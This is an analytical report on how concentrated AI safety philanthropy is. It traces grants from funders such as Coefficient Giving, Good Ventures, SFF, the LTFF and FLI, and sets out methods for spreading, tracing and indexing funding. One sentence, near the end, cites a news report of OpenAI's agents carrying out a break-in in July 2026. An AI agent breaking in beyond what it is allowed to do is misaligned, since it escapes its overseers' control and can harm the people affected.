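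| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0 |
| BlueDot | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | 0 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Redwood Research | 0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0 |
| Total when spread | 18.1 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 22.7 |
| Total by commitment | 54.3 | 138.0 | 0 | 0 |

Spreading FAR.AI's and BlueDot's grants takes $36 million out of 2025 and lowers that year's share from 71% to 69%. This slightly overstates the change, because a spread series should also include the portions of earlier grants that fall in 2025. For example, McAleese mentions a five-year, $11 million award made in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which would still contribute $2.2 million in 2025. McAleese's chart counts the whole award in 2021, and he attributes Open Philanthropy's large swings from year to year to such awards.

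Spreading a multi-year grant over its term gives a better picture of what the recipient can do each year. Coefficient Giving describes its three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI as more than double its previous four years of support, so the earlier support averaged less than $8.5 million a year. The new grant provides about $22.7 million a year, at least 2.7 times as much, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. A chart that counted the whole grant in the year it was committed would show a jump to $68 million, then nothing for two years.

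If every grant lasted *m* years, the amount paid in a given year would be the average of the past *m* years of commitments. With *C* for commitments,

paid in year *t* = (*C*ₜ + *C*ₜ₋₁ + … + *C*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *m*.

Coefficient Giving's own totals are $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. If all of those grants ran for two years, payments in 2025 would be about $260 million. The 2025 share on this measure would fall from 68% to 61% if the other funders paid their grants in full in the year they made them. But if the other funders' commitments had also doubled and also ran for two years, the share would stay at 68%, because Coefficient Giving's payments and the total would shrink in proportion. Timing changes the share only when funders differ in how fast their grantmaking is growing or in how long their grants last.

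Grant lengths probably differ between funders. The LTFF and Manifund mostly make small grants for short projects, while most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Its announcement of the $160 million for Resolution, the largest grant in the field, gives no term, so spreading that grant over several years would require making up a length.

Commitments are the better basis for the main series because funders publish them and readers can check them. A second series that spreads each grant over its term is also worth computing from 2025 onwards, with the assumed terms listed. Mixing the two methods, for example by counting the OpenAI Foundation's payments but Coefficient Giving's commitments, would bias the share upwards.

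### Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

A gift can also arrive years before anyone uses it. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency with a recorded value of $665 million. McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million to AI safety from 2017 until 2023, roughly half as much. Counting the whole gift in 2021 would therefore make Buterin that year's largest donor by a wide margin.

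The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had less than $665 million to give away. Its 2021 tax return shows a $123.6 million loss on sales of assets. If all of that loss came from Buterin's cryptocurrency, the gift was worth about $541 million after the sales. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* show further losses in 2022 and a very large sum paid out in grants.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Recorded value of the gift, 2021 | 665 |
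| Loss on sales of assets, 2021 | −123.6 |
| FLI's net assets, end of 2021 | 537.1 |
| Net investment losses, 2022 | −150.8 |
| Grants to charitable organisations, 2022 | −372.7 |
| FLI's net assets, end of 2022 | 11.6 |

The rows don't add up exactly because FLI had some other income and spending. Losses over the two years came to about $274 million, or two-fifths of the recorded value.

Much of the $372.7 million that FLI granted in 2022 went to sister organisations, so the total doesn't show when the money reached the field. A 2022 tax return republished by the site Siviq shows $162.6 million going from a related body, almost certainly FLI, to the Lightcone Foundation, a new charity whose four directors all sat on FLI's board. The Future of Life Foundation, the other sister charity founded around then, took in $25.0 million that year, according to the data service Cause IQ. If that money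 also came from FLI, the two charities received half of FLI's 2022 grants. The grant schedule attached to FLI's own return should list the recipients of the other $185 million.

The Lightcone Foundation then made one grant in 2022, of $10 million, to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Lightcone ended the year with $147.7 million. In 2025 it paid $45.2 million back to FLI, which was 99% of FLI's revenue. FLI says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment and that endowment funds covered its 2025 spending, so this payment was probably Buterin's money returning to FLI. A database that counted each transfer as a grant would count some of the same dollars more than once, across 2021, 2022 and 2025.

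McAleese's chart leaves out the $665 million gift to FLI but includes two other cryptocurrency gifts, about $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $25 million to FLI. Leaving out the largest gift is sensible, but size alone is a poor reason. A more consistent rule would count a gift when the donor commits it if the recipient does the work itself. If the recipient is an endowment or grantmaker, the rule would count the money when it goes to someone who does the work. The research institute's $15 million would then stay in 2021. Both gifts to FLI would be counted gradually, as FLI and its sister bodies spent the money or passed it to outsiders, and credited to Buterin.

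The later accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) make it possible to apply the rule, though not precisely. *2024 FLI Audited Financials* shows grants of $7.3 million in 2024 and $9.2 million in 2023. An earlier statement gave $9.9 million for 2023, and almost exactly the difference now appears under FLI's other programmes. Grants rose to $26.7 million in 2025, but FLI's public page for that year lists only $7.1 million. The recipients of the other $19.6 million aren't listed in the accounts, and some may again be sister organisations. FLI's outside grants in 2025 were therefore between $7.1 million and $26.7 million. Using the higher figure would lower Coefficient Giving's share that year from 71% to 69%.

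## Tracing regranted money to its original donors

When a donor gives to a fund that regrants the money, counting both grants overstates the field's total funding. Counting only the fund's grant corrects the total but credits the fund with the donor's money. If that donor is the field's largest, either error understates the top donor's share.

Farquhar ran into both problems in his 2017 estimate for AI Impacts. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for SAIRC, an AI strategy centre, through the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Farquhar listed the centre under Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which did the work. Counting money where the work happens avoids most double counting, but it doesn't show who paid. Farquhar also warned that he might have missed some double counting because regranting was so common.

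### The procedure

1. List every organisation that both receives and makes grants. Search the donors' lists for its name and for the names of any bodies that hold its money. Open Philanthropy's 2022 award to EA Funds, for example, went through the Centre for Effective Altruism.
2. Write down each fund's income for the year by source.
3. Remove every grant from one funder to another, so that only grants to the people who do the work remain.
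4. Divide each fund's remaining grants among its sources in proportion to what they paid in. If the fund publishes the donor behind each grant, use that instead.
5. Where a source is itself a fund, replace it with that fund's own sources, and repeat.
6. Stop at a person, a company or a government, although government programmes can contain donated money too. Keep unidentified donors in a separate column.
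7. Check that the donors' totals add up to the grants left after step 3.

The proportional division in step 4 is a convention, because once donations are pooled, nobody can tell which donor's money paid for which grant. It works for estimating whose wealth funded the grants, but it doesn't show what would have happened if one donor had not given.

### An example to check by hand

Suppose that two donors, P and Q, and two funds move the following sums in one year, in millions of dollars.

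| From | To researchers | To Fund 1 | To Fund 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor P | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Donor Q | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Fund 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Fund 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

P supplied $4 million of Fund 1's $10 million, so 40% of what Fund 1 pays out is P's money. Fund 2 got half its money from Fund 1 and half from Q, so P's share of Fund 2 is half of 40%, or 20%. P's total is therefore 60 + 40% of 5 + 20% of 10, or $64 million. Q's is 20 + 60% of 5 + 80% of 10, or $31 million. The two totals add up to the $95 million the researchers received.

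| Method | P's money, $ million | Total, $ million | P's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all four lists | 64 | 115 | 56% |
| Subtract only P's grant to Fund 1 | 60 | 111 | 54% |
| Remove all grants between funders, without tracing | 60 | 95 | 63% |
| Trace | 64 | 95 | 67% |

For longer chains, the same calculation works in matrix form. Let *F* be a table with one row per fund, showing what fraction of its income came from each other fund. Let *D* show what fraction came from each original donor. If *S* is the traced fraction of each fund's money that belongs to each donor, then

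*S* = *D* + *FS*, and so *S* = (*I* − *F*)⁻¹*D*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. In the example, the rows of *F* are (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), and those of *D* are (0.4, 0.6) and (0, 0.5). The result for *S* is (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8), as above. If *g* is the row of each fund's grants to researchers and *d* the row of each donor's direct grants, the donors' totals are *d* + *gS*.

Substituting by hand is enough when money flows in only one direction. The inverse is useful when two funds finance each other in the same year. It exists as long as every fund gets some of its money from an original donor, directly or through other funds.

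### Unknown donors and money from earlier years

When a fund doesn't name all its donors, as many don't, an analyst can calculate the largest donor's share twice, first assuming that none of the unidentified money came from that donor and then assuming that all of it did. The two results differ by the unidentified money divided by the total. With the 2025 total of $573 million used above, $5.7 million of unidentified money changes the share by one percentage point, so small funds are often not worth tracing.

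A fund may also grant money that it received in an earlier year. Let *X* be the largest donor's gifts to the fund this year, *G* the fund's grants, *B* its balance at the start of the year and *E* its balance at the end. The amount of the donor's money in this year's grants is then

- at least *X* − *E* (or zero, if that is negative), if as much of it as possible stayed in the bank
- at most *X* + *B* (or *G*, if that is smaller), if the whole opening balance was the donor's too.

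A better estimate treats the balance as a mixture of donors' money. It starts with each donor's fraction of the opening balance, recalculates the fractions after adding the year's income, and applies the new fractions to both the grants and the remaining balance. This requires accounts going back several years, which few of these funds publish.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF is the best documented case, but even its figures differ between sources. Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, reported in a fundraising appeal that Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and 84% of the funding for its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund. Bergal and colleagues put the LTFF figure at about 45%. According to McAleese, about half of the LTFF's funding came from direct donations and the rest from other institutions.

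The LTFF paid out $12 million in 2022, so Open Philanthropy's share would be $4.8–5.4 million if the grants drew on the same mix of donors as the fund's income. That assumption is doubtful. For the sister fund, 84% of its $13 million in payouts is another $10.9 million, bringing the total to about $16 million. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022) lists an award of only $7.8 million, which covered both funds for two years. Either the funds were also spending money from earlier years, or Open Philanthropy gave them more than that award.

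Some of the LTFF's other money came through a longer chain. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) mentions that the LTFF had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for $1–1.5 million, and McAleese lists SFF among the LTFF's significant donors. SFF's money is mostly Tallinn's, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) names FLI as a second funder of its late-2023 round, and FLI's money came largely from Vitalik Buterin. Part of SFF's 2023 total therefore has to be traced one step further, which affects Tallinn's share but not the largest donor's.

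McAleese reports that the LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. The public awards are not enough to confirm or refute this figure. Good Ventures lists awards of $3.15 million, evidently from February 2023, $3.37 million from May (*Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support*, 2023), and $5.03 million from December. These total $11.5 million, but they also paid for the LTFF's sister fund and running costs, and Good Ventures doesn't publish the split between the two funds. McAleese's figure may be the February award, which both funds shared, because the two amounts are so close.

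The December award is easier to interpret. Caleb Parikh's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) announced that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants to the two funds with a six-month match, adding $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. By 21 December the LTFF had used its full $3.5 million and the sister fund had used $1.3 million, for a total of $4.8 million. If the December award paid for the match, about $0.2 million of it was left for running costs, and the LTFF's share was $3.5 million, much of which probably went into grants in 2024.

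The match was supposed to make the LTFF more independent, but Open Philanthropy provided two-thirds of the matched money, a higher fraction than in 2022. The match did change the effect of an outside donation. Linch explained that under the old system, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give the fund a dollar less and spend it elsewhere. Tracing would have attributed part of the LTFF's grants to public donors in both years, although before the match some of those donors may in effect have been adding to Open Philanthropy's other programmes.

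### The effect on the 2023 share

McAleese's totals for 2023 are $46 million for Open Philanthropy, $30 million for SFF and $4.3 million for the AI part of the LTFF's grants. Before tracing, Open Philanthropy has 57% of the $80.3 million. The table shows its share under different assumptions about where the LTFF's money came from. I assume that the $46 million includes no grants to the LTFF.

| Part of the LTFF's grants paid for by Open Philanthropy | $ million | Open Philanthropy's share |
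|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57% |
| 40%, as in 2022 | 1.7 | 59% |
| 46%, or $3.1 million of the $6.67 million granted | 2.0 | 60% |
| Two-thirds, as under the match | 2.9 | 61% |
| All | 4.3 | 63% |

Tracing therefore raises the share by two to four percentage points under any reasonable assumption, and by less than six under the most extreme ones. These are shares of three funders' money; the effect on shares of the whole field's funding would be smaller.

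Timing adds little uncertainty in this case. The LTFF had $992,871 in reserve in early July 2023, about one month's spending. If it held roughly $1 million at both ends of the year and McAleese's $3.1 million is correct, then by the bounds above, $2.1–4.1 million of the $6.67 million granted came from Open Philanthropy. The share would then be between 59% and 61%.

Open Philanthropy also paid EA Funds' running costs, around $700,000 a year for all four funds. Dividing the LTFF's grants among its donors leaves this money out. If costs were proportional to payouts, the LTFF's part would be about $0.2 million, and including it would raise Open Philanthropy's share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

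### McAleese's shortcut

McAleese avoids double counting by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total and counting the LTFF's grants in full. This gives the right total for the field, which his chart was meant to show, but the wrong top-donor share, because it credits the LTFF with Open Philanthropy's money.

For measuring concentration, the shortcut is less accurate than making no correction. Let *R* be the largest donor's regranted money, *T* the correct total and *s* the correct share. The shortcut understates the share by *R*/*T*. Adding up both lists without correction understates it by *sR*/(*T* + *R*), which is always smaller. If $2.0 million of the LTFF's AI grants in 2023 came from Open Philanthropy, tracing the money gives Open Philanthropy a share of 60%, adding up both lists gives 58% and the shortcut gives 57%.

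There may have been nothing to subtract. Good Ventures categorized its grants to EA Funds as effective altruism community building, so a search of its AI grants would not have found them. Anyone who starts from such a search should add the traced money to the donor's total without subtracting anything.

### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot is harder to classify than the LTFF because it runs courses as well as making grants. By 1 November 2026 it had awarded $9.15 million, almost all of it that year, according to Manifund. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years for general support, so BlueDot could spend it on staff, courses or grants.

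If the main series counts Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million award in full in 2025, it should add only those 2026 BlueDot grants that were paid for by other donors. BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total, so the award is 36% of the money raised. If BlueDot's $9.15 million in grants drew on its donors' money in the same proportion, about $3.3 million came from Coefficient Giving and $5.9 million was new. The true figure for new money could be anywhere from zero to $9.15 million.

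The proportion is probably too low for recent grants. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its career-transition funding programme to BlueDot, with a grant of unknown size to support it. Career-transition grants already make up $5.65 million of BlueDot's total. But Manifund expects BlueDot to give away $11 million in 2026, compared with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, so even the widest bounds hardly change that year's share.

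The other $45.4 million that BlueDot has raised matters more. If it came from donors who publish no grant lists, the total for the field is too low. If it came from Coefficient Giving, that funder's total may be incomplete. Asking BlueDot for a list of its donors would be more useful than tracing its small grants.

### Manifund and AISTOF

Manifund expects the overlaps between rows of its funder table to have little effect on the overall picture. The known overlap for 2025 is the $1.75 million that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) granted through Manifund, which is 30% of the $5.9 million that passed through the platform that year. Counting it once instead of twice raises Coefficient Giving's share by only about 0.2 percentage points.

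Much of Manifund's remaining money is traceable because the platform makes its projects and donations public. Its regranting programme, in which Manifund gives individuals a budget to grant as they choose, adds a step between donor and recipient. Manifund (2026) reports that 13 of these regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. The sources to record are the donors who funded the budgets, not the regrantors. For some grants, the regrantor may soon also be a donor, because Manifund has begun asking regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets.

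AISTOF's money can't be traced to its original donors from public records. AISTOF reports raising more than $30 million but doesn't break that down by donor, and the $15 million in Manifund's table for 2025 is mostly a guess.

If Coefficient Giving's donors supplied all the money that AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF granted in 2025, and none of it was in Coefficient Giving's own lists, counting it would add $20 million to Coefficient Giving's $409 million, after removing the known duplicate. Its share would rise from 71% to 75%. This is an upper bound, and there is no evidence that the true figure is near it.

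### The first Lightcone Commons round

Lightcone Commons is a platform where several funders consider the same applications and share the cost of grants. Its July 2026 launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), gave a tentative list of funders for the first round. The last two columns of the table show how much of each contribution could be Moskovitz's money. The two anonymous donors count as people other than Moskovitz, since he has his own entry.

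| Funder | $ million | Moskovitz, low | Moskovitz, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two anonymous donors | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| LTFF | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an LTFF spin-off | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two smaller named donors | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24.3 | 5 | 9 |

On these figures, Moskovitz's share of the round is between 21% and 37%. It is 24% if we use the LTFF's 2022 mix and assume that the spin-off has none of his money.

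However, the 2022 mix is a rough guide to the sources of the LTFF's contribution. The fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed, three times what it granted in 2025, so donors must have given much of that money in earlier years, possibly during the match. If the match ratio applied, $1.3 million of the LTFF's $2 million would be Moskovitz's. Another $0.9 million of the balance went to start the Transformative AI Fund. According to *Closing the LTFF*, this is seed money for the new fund's first independent grants, so money for those grants also came from the LTFF's donors.

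By November 2026 the expected size of the round had grown to about $45 million, and the website no longer listed amounts for Tallinn or Moskovitz. If the July contributions still stand, outsiders cannot identify the source of the other $20.7 million, and Moskovitz's share could be anywhere from 11% to 66%. That range is too wide to use in a yearly series, so it would be better to leave the round in a separate row until the platform publishes results by funder.

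The platform should be able to trace regranted money to its original donors, because its software calculates who pays for each grant. When two funders support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, up to the total that both want the project to receive. If Tallinn had $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, and both wanted a project to receive $90,000, Tallinn would pay $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000. If Moskovitz wanted the project to receive $120,000, he would pay the last $30,000 alone.

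Immediate grants on the platform could still be double counted. Funders can give a trusted person a budget for these grants, and the next round pays that budget back. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the round later allocates $50,000 to it, the first $10,000 of the allocation refills the budget and the project receives $40,000 more. Adding the immediate grants to the round allocations would show $60,000 for a project that received $50,000.

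## Separating whose money it is from who decides

Tracing a grant to its original donor shows whose money it was, but someone else may have chosen the recipient. The concentration of donors and the concentration of decisions are therefore separate measurements, and one can change without the other. Each hypothetical case below involves $100 million of grants in one year.

| Case | Largest donor's share | Largest decider's share |
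|---|---|---|
| One donor picks every grant | 100% | 100% |
| One donor gives ten people $10 million each to grant as they like | 100% | 10% |
| Ten equal donors each pick their own grants | 10% | 10% |
| Ten equal donors, seven of whom follow the same adviser | 10% | 70% |
| Ten equal donors put everything into one fund | 10% | 100% |

A decider here is the person or body whose judgement determines who gets the money. In SFF's 2025 round, twelve recommenders allocated Jaan Tallinn's money, which is close to the case of one donor and ten deciders. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, so it is closer to the case of the single fund.

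New donors can lower one measure while raising the other. Coefficient Giving has asked other philanthropists to correct its blind spots, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that this works only if they don't outsource their decisions to Coefficient Giving. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.)

### How Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving divide the decision

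Coefficient Giving's staff investigate possible grants and recommend them to Good Ventures or another donor, who can accept or decline. Good Ventures has no staff and leaves most of the selection to Coefficient Giving's. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 lists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz as each working an average of one hour a week for the foundation. It paid out $321 million in grants that year, more than two people could have investigated in their spare time, even if the reported hours are only nominal.

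Good Ventures turns down some recommendations. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, had described the same limit in an online forum in late 2024. He said its boundaries were fuzzy and that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre groups to other donors. Oliver Habryka, who later launched Lightcone Commons, replied that those donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, though he wasn't sure of the rate.

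A grants database doesn't show vetoes of this kind, because it lists only projects that were funded. For the main series, it makes sense to credit Coefficient Giving with the decisions, since its staff pick the recipients, and to note that Good Ventures can refuse to fund them. Finding out which projects can't get funded at all would require a list of declined recommendations, which neither organisation publishes.

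Announcements often present the organization that decided on a grant as its donor. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its "largest grant ever", for malaria nets, but the text of the announcement explains that Good Ventures funded its $212 million part. Anyone who builds a donor column from such headlines will record the decider instead of the donor.

### The dispute over 95%

In the same forum exchange, Habryka wrote that Good Ventures accounted for 95% or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that this was likely to continue. Muehlhauser replied that this wasn't true, including for his own team.

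Later figures make it possible to test whether Good Ventures' share was 95%, though only for all causes together. Of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, about $200 million came from other donors, which puts Good Ventures' share at about 80%. Coefficient Giving also reported that its total giving grew by more than 50% that year and that the outside money more than doubled. This implies that the 2024 total was roughly $667 million, with roughly $100 million from outside donors, which puts Good Ventures' share at about 85%. If the share had been 95%, outside donors would have given only about $33 million in 2024, and their giving would have grown sixfold in a year, which Coefficient Giving would be unlikely to describe as "more than doubled".

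Muehlhauser was right about the money that passed through Open Philanthropy, but Habryka wanted to exclude grants that the other donors would have made anyway. When Muehlhauser cited a pooled project as a counterexample, Habryka estimated the other donors' part of it at about $20 million a year. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million, a small amount compared with the roughly $600 million a year he attributed to Good Ventures. He offered to bet that, with this adjustment, Good Ventures' share for 2024 would exceed 90%.

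Good Ventures' adjusted share of the influenced giving is *G* / (*G* + *cX*), where *G* is Good Ventures' money, *X* is the outside donors' money and *c* is the fraction of *X* for which Open Philanthropy deserves credit.

| Credit for outside donors' money (*c*) | Good Ventures' share, 2024 | Good Ventures' share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 92% | 89% |
| 25% | 96% | 94% |

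Habryka would have won the bet for any *c* below about 63%, which seems quite likely. His 95% figure holds only if *c* is below 30%, which is a heavy discount. Nobody has measured *c*, which would require interviewing the donors, so a yearly series should use the unadjusted share.

The top donor's share of AI safety funding in 2025 could still lie anywhere between the earlier figures of 57% and 71%. Coefficient Giving told Transformer that its global health and wellbeing work had attracted over $300 million from outside donors in recent years, about as much as all the outside money in 2024 and 2025 combined. If most of it arrived in those two years, little was left for AI, and the earlier guess that outsiders paid for a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025 is too high. But Muehlhauser's denial covered his own AI policy team, and Habryka accepted that the top donor's share might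 be substantially lower there.

### SFF's 2026 main round

Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) help decide grants, but funders can adjust the final amounts. SFF explained in 2023 that its results came from numerical inputs by both groups. Each funder sets how much to defer to each recommender.

The 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had two large funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz. The application page named only Tallinn and set out his priorities, so applicants wrote their proposals with his guidance in mind. Moskovitz joined later and paid for nearly half of the round. Manifund mistakenly calls this the first SFF round with more than one funder; the late-2023 round also had several.

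Twelve recommenders worked in three panels, or tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. A further $10.40 million is attributed to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", apparently an average of the human recommenders' estimates. How concentrated the $63.13 million looks depends heavily on what we count.

| Counted by | Shares of the round |
|---|---|
| Donor | Tallinn 54% ($34.10 million), Moskovitz 46% ($29.03 million) |
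| Organisation | SFF 100% |
| Track | Freedom 49%, Main 21%, synthetic average 16%, Fairness 13% |
| Individual recommender | Twelve people, with no published amounts |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced that its Freedom Track had three recommenders in 2025. If it had three again in 2026, each allocated about $10.4 million on average, or 16% of the round.

Treating the twelve as independent deciders would still overstate how widely SFF spreads its decisions. SFF expected the Freedom Track to allocate $2–4 million, but it allocated $31.22 million. High scores from its recommenders may explain part of the difference, but the funders' choices about whom to trust probably explain some of it too. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, also declined to facilitate some grants that the evaluators recommended. When SFF withdrew John Wentworth's grant in October, it said the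 funders would not pay the remainder. Nine outside organisations gave non-binding opinions on 30–35 proposed grants, so they count as advisers.

Counting by who decides credits SFF with the full $63.13 million. Counting by donor adds $29.03 million to the Moskovitz and Tuna total, provided that Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026 doesn't already include it. The forecasts in Manifund's table total about $1.85 billion, so the choice changes the top share of the field's funding by only 1.6 percentage points, but it has a much larger effect on SFF's own rank.

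Splitting SFF into tracks while leaving Coefficient Giving whole would bias the comparison, because Coefficient Giving also has separate teams. Muehlhauser said that its AI staff often disagreed about which grants to recommend and never settled disagreements by majority vote. Its technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025, 27% of the $573 million counted for the field. The largest decision-maker's share that year is therefore 71% if each organisation counts as one decision-maker, or at least 27% if each team does. Organisations are the better unit for the main series because their leaders set the teams' budgets and hire the people who run them.

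### Counting advice

Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that it was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. A donor who takes advice can refuse a grant, but a donor who has paid into a pooled fund usually can't. A workable rule is therefore to count the fund manager as the decider for grants from a pooled fund, and the donor as the decider for grants an adviser suggested, with the adviser recorded in a separate column. The adviser's share of funding can then be calculated both with and without the advised money.

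The guess about outside donors in 2025 shows how much is at stake. If $82 million of Coefficient Giving's $409 million came from them, and *a* is the weight given to advice, then Coefficient Giving's share of the field's decisions is

(327 + 82*a*) / 573.

That comes to 57% if advice counts for nothing, 64% if it counts for half and 71% if it counts in full. The calculation assumes that Coefficient Giving's public lists include all the advised grants. Some are probably missing, because a donor who gives independently doesn't have to report the grant to anyone.

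The rate at which donors accept an adviser's recommendations is an unreliable basis for setting *a*, because a high rate could mean either that the donor trusts the adviser or that the adviser has learned to propose only what the donor already likes. It is better to ask donors how many of their grants the adviser had never suggested. A donor who finds half of their grants elsewhere has a working alternative to the adviser, however often they accept the adviser's recommendations.

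Some advice to donors can't be counted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lets any donor read the recommenders' views on what to fund beyond Tallinn's money. If a donor made a grant based on those views, it would be in the donor's name, and outsiders couldn't tell that it reflected SFF's judgement.

Advisers may also depend on one another. Longview Philanthropy and AISTOF run their own funds, and Coefficient Giving describes them as independent of it. But the Good Ventures Foundation return shows a payment of $769,680 for Longview's "collaborative AI policy work" in the year to June 2023. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, and Ajeya Cotra, who left Coefficient Giving in 2025, both sit on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were SFF recommenders in 2025 and are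 now evaluators for Lightcone Commons. The OpenAI Foundation has hired senior staff from both Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and Alexander Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving and the foundation compare notes.

Funders should not be counted as one decider just because they share an adviser or one employs the other's former staff. A shared adviser is only one of several people who influence a decision, and a former employee may have left because of a disagreement. But funders who consult the same people may overlook the same projects, so a project that one funder rejects may have less chance with the next than a list of ten separate names suggests. Overlap between their grant lists is a poor test of shared influence, because a strong organisation will attract several funders even if they never speak. Publishing a table of who advises or decides for more than one funder beside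 the index would be more informative than adjusting the index itself.

### The assets behind the money

Donors who decide independently can still lose their money at the same time. For AI safety donors, the obvious common cause would be a fall in the value of AI companies.

Good Ventures' filings don't establish that it owns shares in Anthropic. The latest available list of its holdings, in the return for the year to June 2023, includes hundreds of companies but not Anthropic. Private companies such as Impossible Foods and Helion Energy are on the list, so a direct stake in Anthropic should have been too. The foundation could have held an indirect stake through the $1.02 billion it reports only as "private equity" and "venture capital". Moskovitz and Tuna could also own shares outside the foundation. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows that total assets rose from $5.86 billion to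 $7.94 billion in the following year, but it doesn't list the holdings.

The 2023 return does show a large exposure to AI through other holdings. Microsoft, Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet and ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, accounted for $1.11 billion of the $2.41 billion in listed shares, or 46%. Adding Amazon and ten suppliers of chips, chipmaking tools and data-centre equipment brings the total to $1.49 billion, or 62% of the shares and a quarter of all the foundation's assets. The return lists no shares in Meta, which owns Facebook, where the fortune began.

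Other evidence does tie several of the field's donors to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic also invested, according to Anthropic's announcement. The funders associated with these four account for $484 million of the $573 million counted for 2025, or 84%. The 84% doesn't measure how much of the field's money depends on Anthropic, because the announcement doesn't show how much each investor bought or still owns, and all four have other assets.

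The newer money is more exposed to changes in the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders and employees would fund their pledged giving from Anthropic shares. The two companies compete, so one could gain while the other loses, but a general loss of confidence in AI would lower the value of both. Astralis is a partial exception because it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, though its donors may own AI shares as investors.

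With enough information, this exposure could have its own index. If donor *i* supplies a share *s*ᵢ of the field's money and holds a fraction *a*ᵢ of their wealth in AI companies, then the field's exposure is

*E* = *s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*a*ₙ.

If three equal donors hold 25%, 80% and 100% of their wealth in AI shares, *E* is 68%. If AI share prices then halved and each donor cut their giving in proportion to their losses, the field would lose 34% of its money, about as much as if one of the three had left. The top-donor share would not reflect this risk, since each donor supplies only a third of the money.

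TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* makes the stronger claim that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. Its example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. TNW may be right about future funding, but Coefficient Giving's grants so far have come mostly from an older fortune.

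An established foundation can also keep giving when its assets shrink. In the year to June 2022, Good Ventures' total assets fell 9%, from $4.38 billion to $4.00 billion, while its charitable payments doubled from $168 million to $344 million. Those payments were still less than a tenth of its assets. A donor whose wealth is mostly unsold shares in one company is less able to do this, so *E* should be computed separately for donors with diversified endowments and donors who still depend on a single company.

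## Choosing and computing a concentration index

Lists of funders and amounts are hard to compare across years, so analysts usually reduce each list to an index. The common indices differ mainly in how much weight they give small funders, which are also the funders most often missing from the records.

This example uses the 2025 column of Manifund's funder table. The rows are grantmakers, so the results show who moved the money, and flaws in the figures carry over to the results. Manifund lists the Future of Life Institute's $7.1 million outside its main table, so the total here is $566.2 million instead of the $573 million used earlier.

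| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 0.5218 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 0.0112 |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 0.0038 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 0.0028 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 0.0007 |
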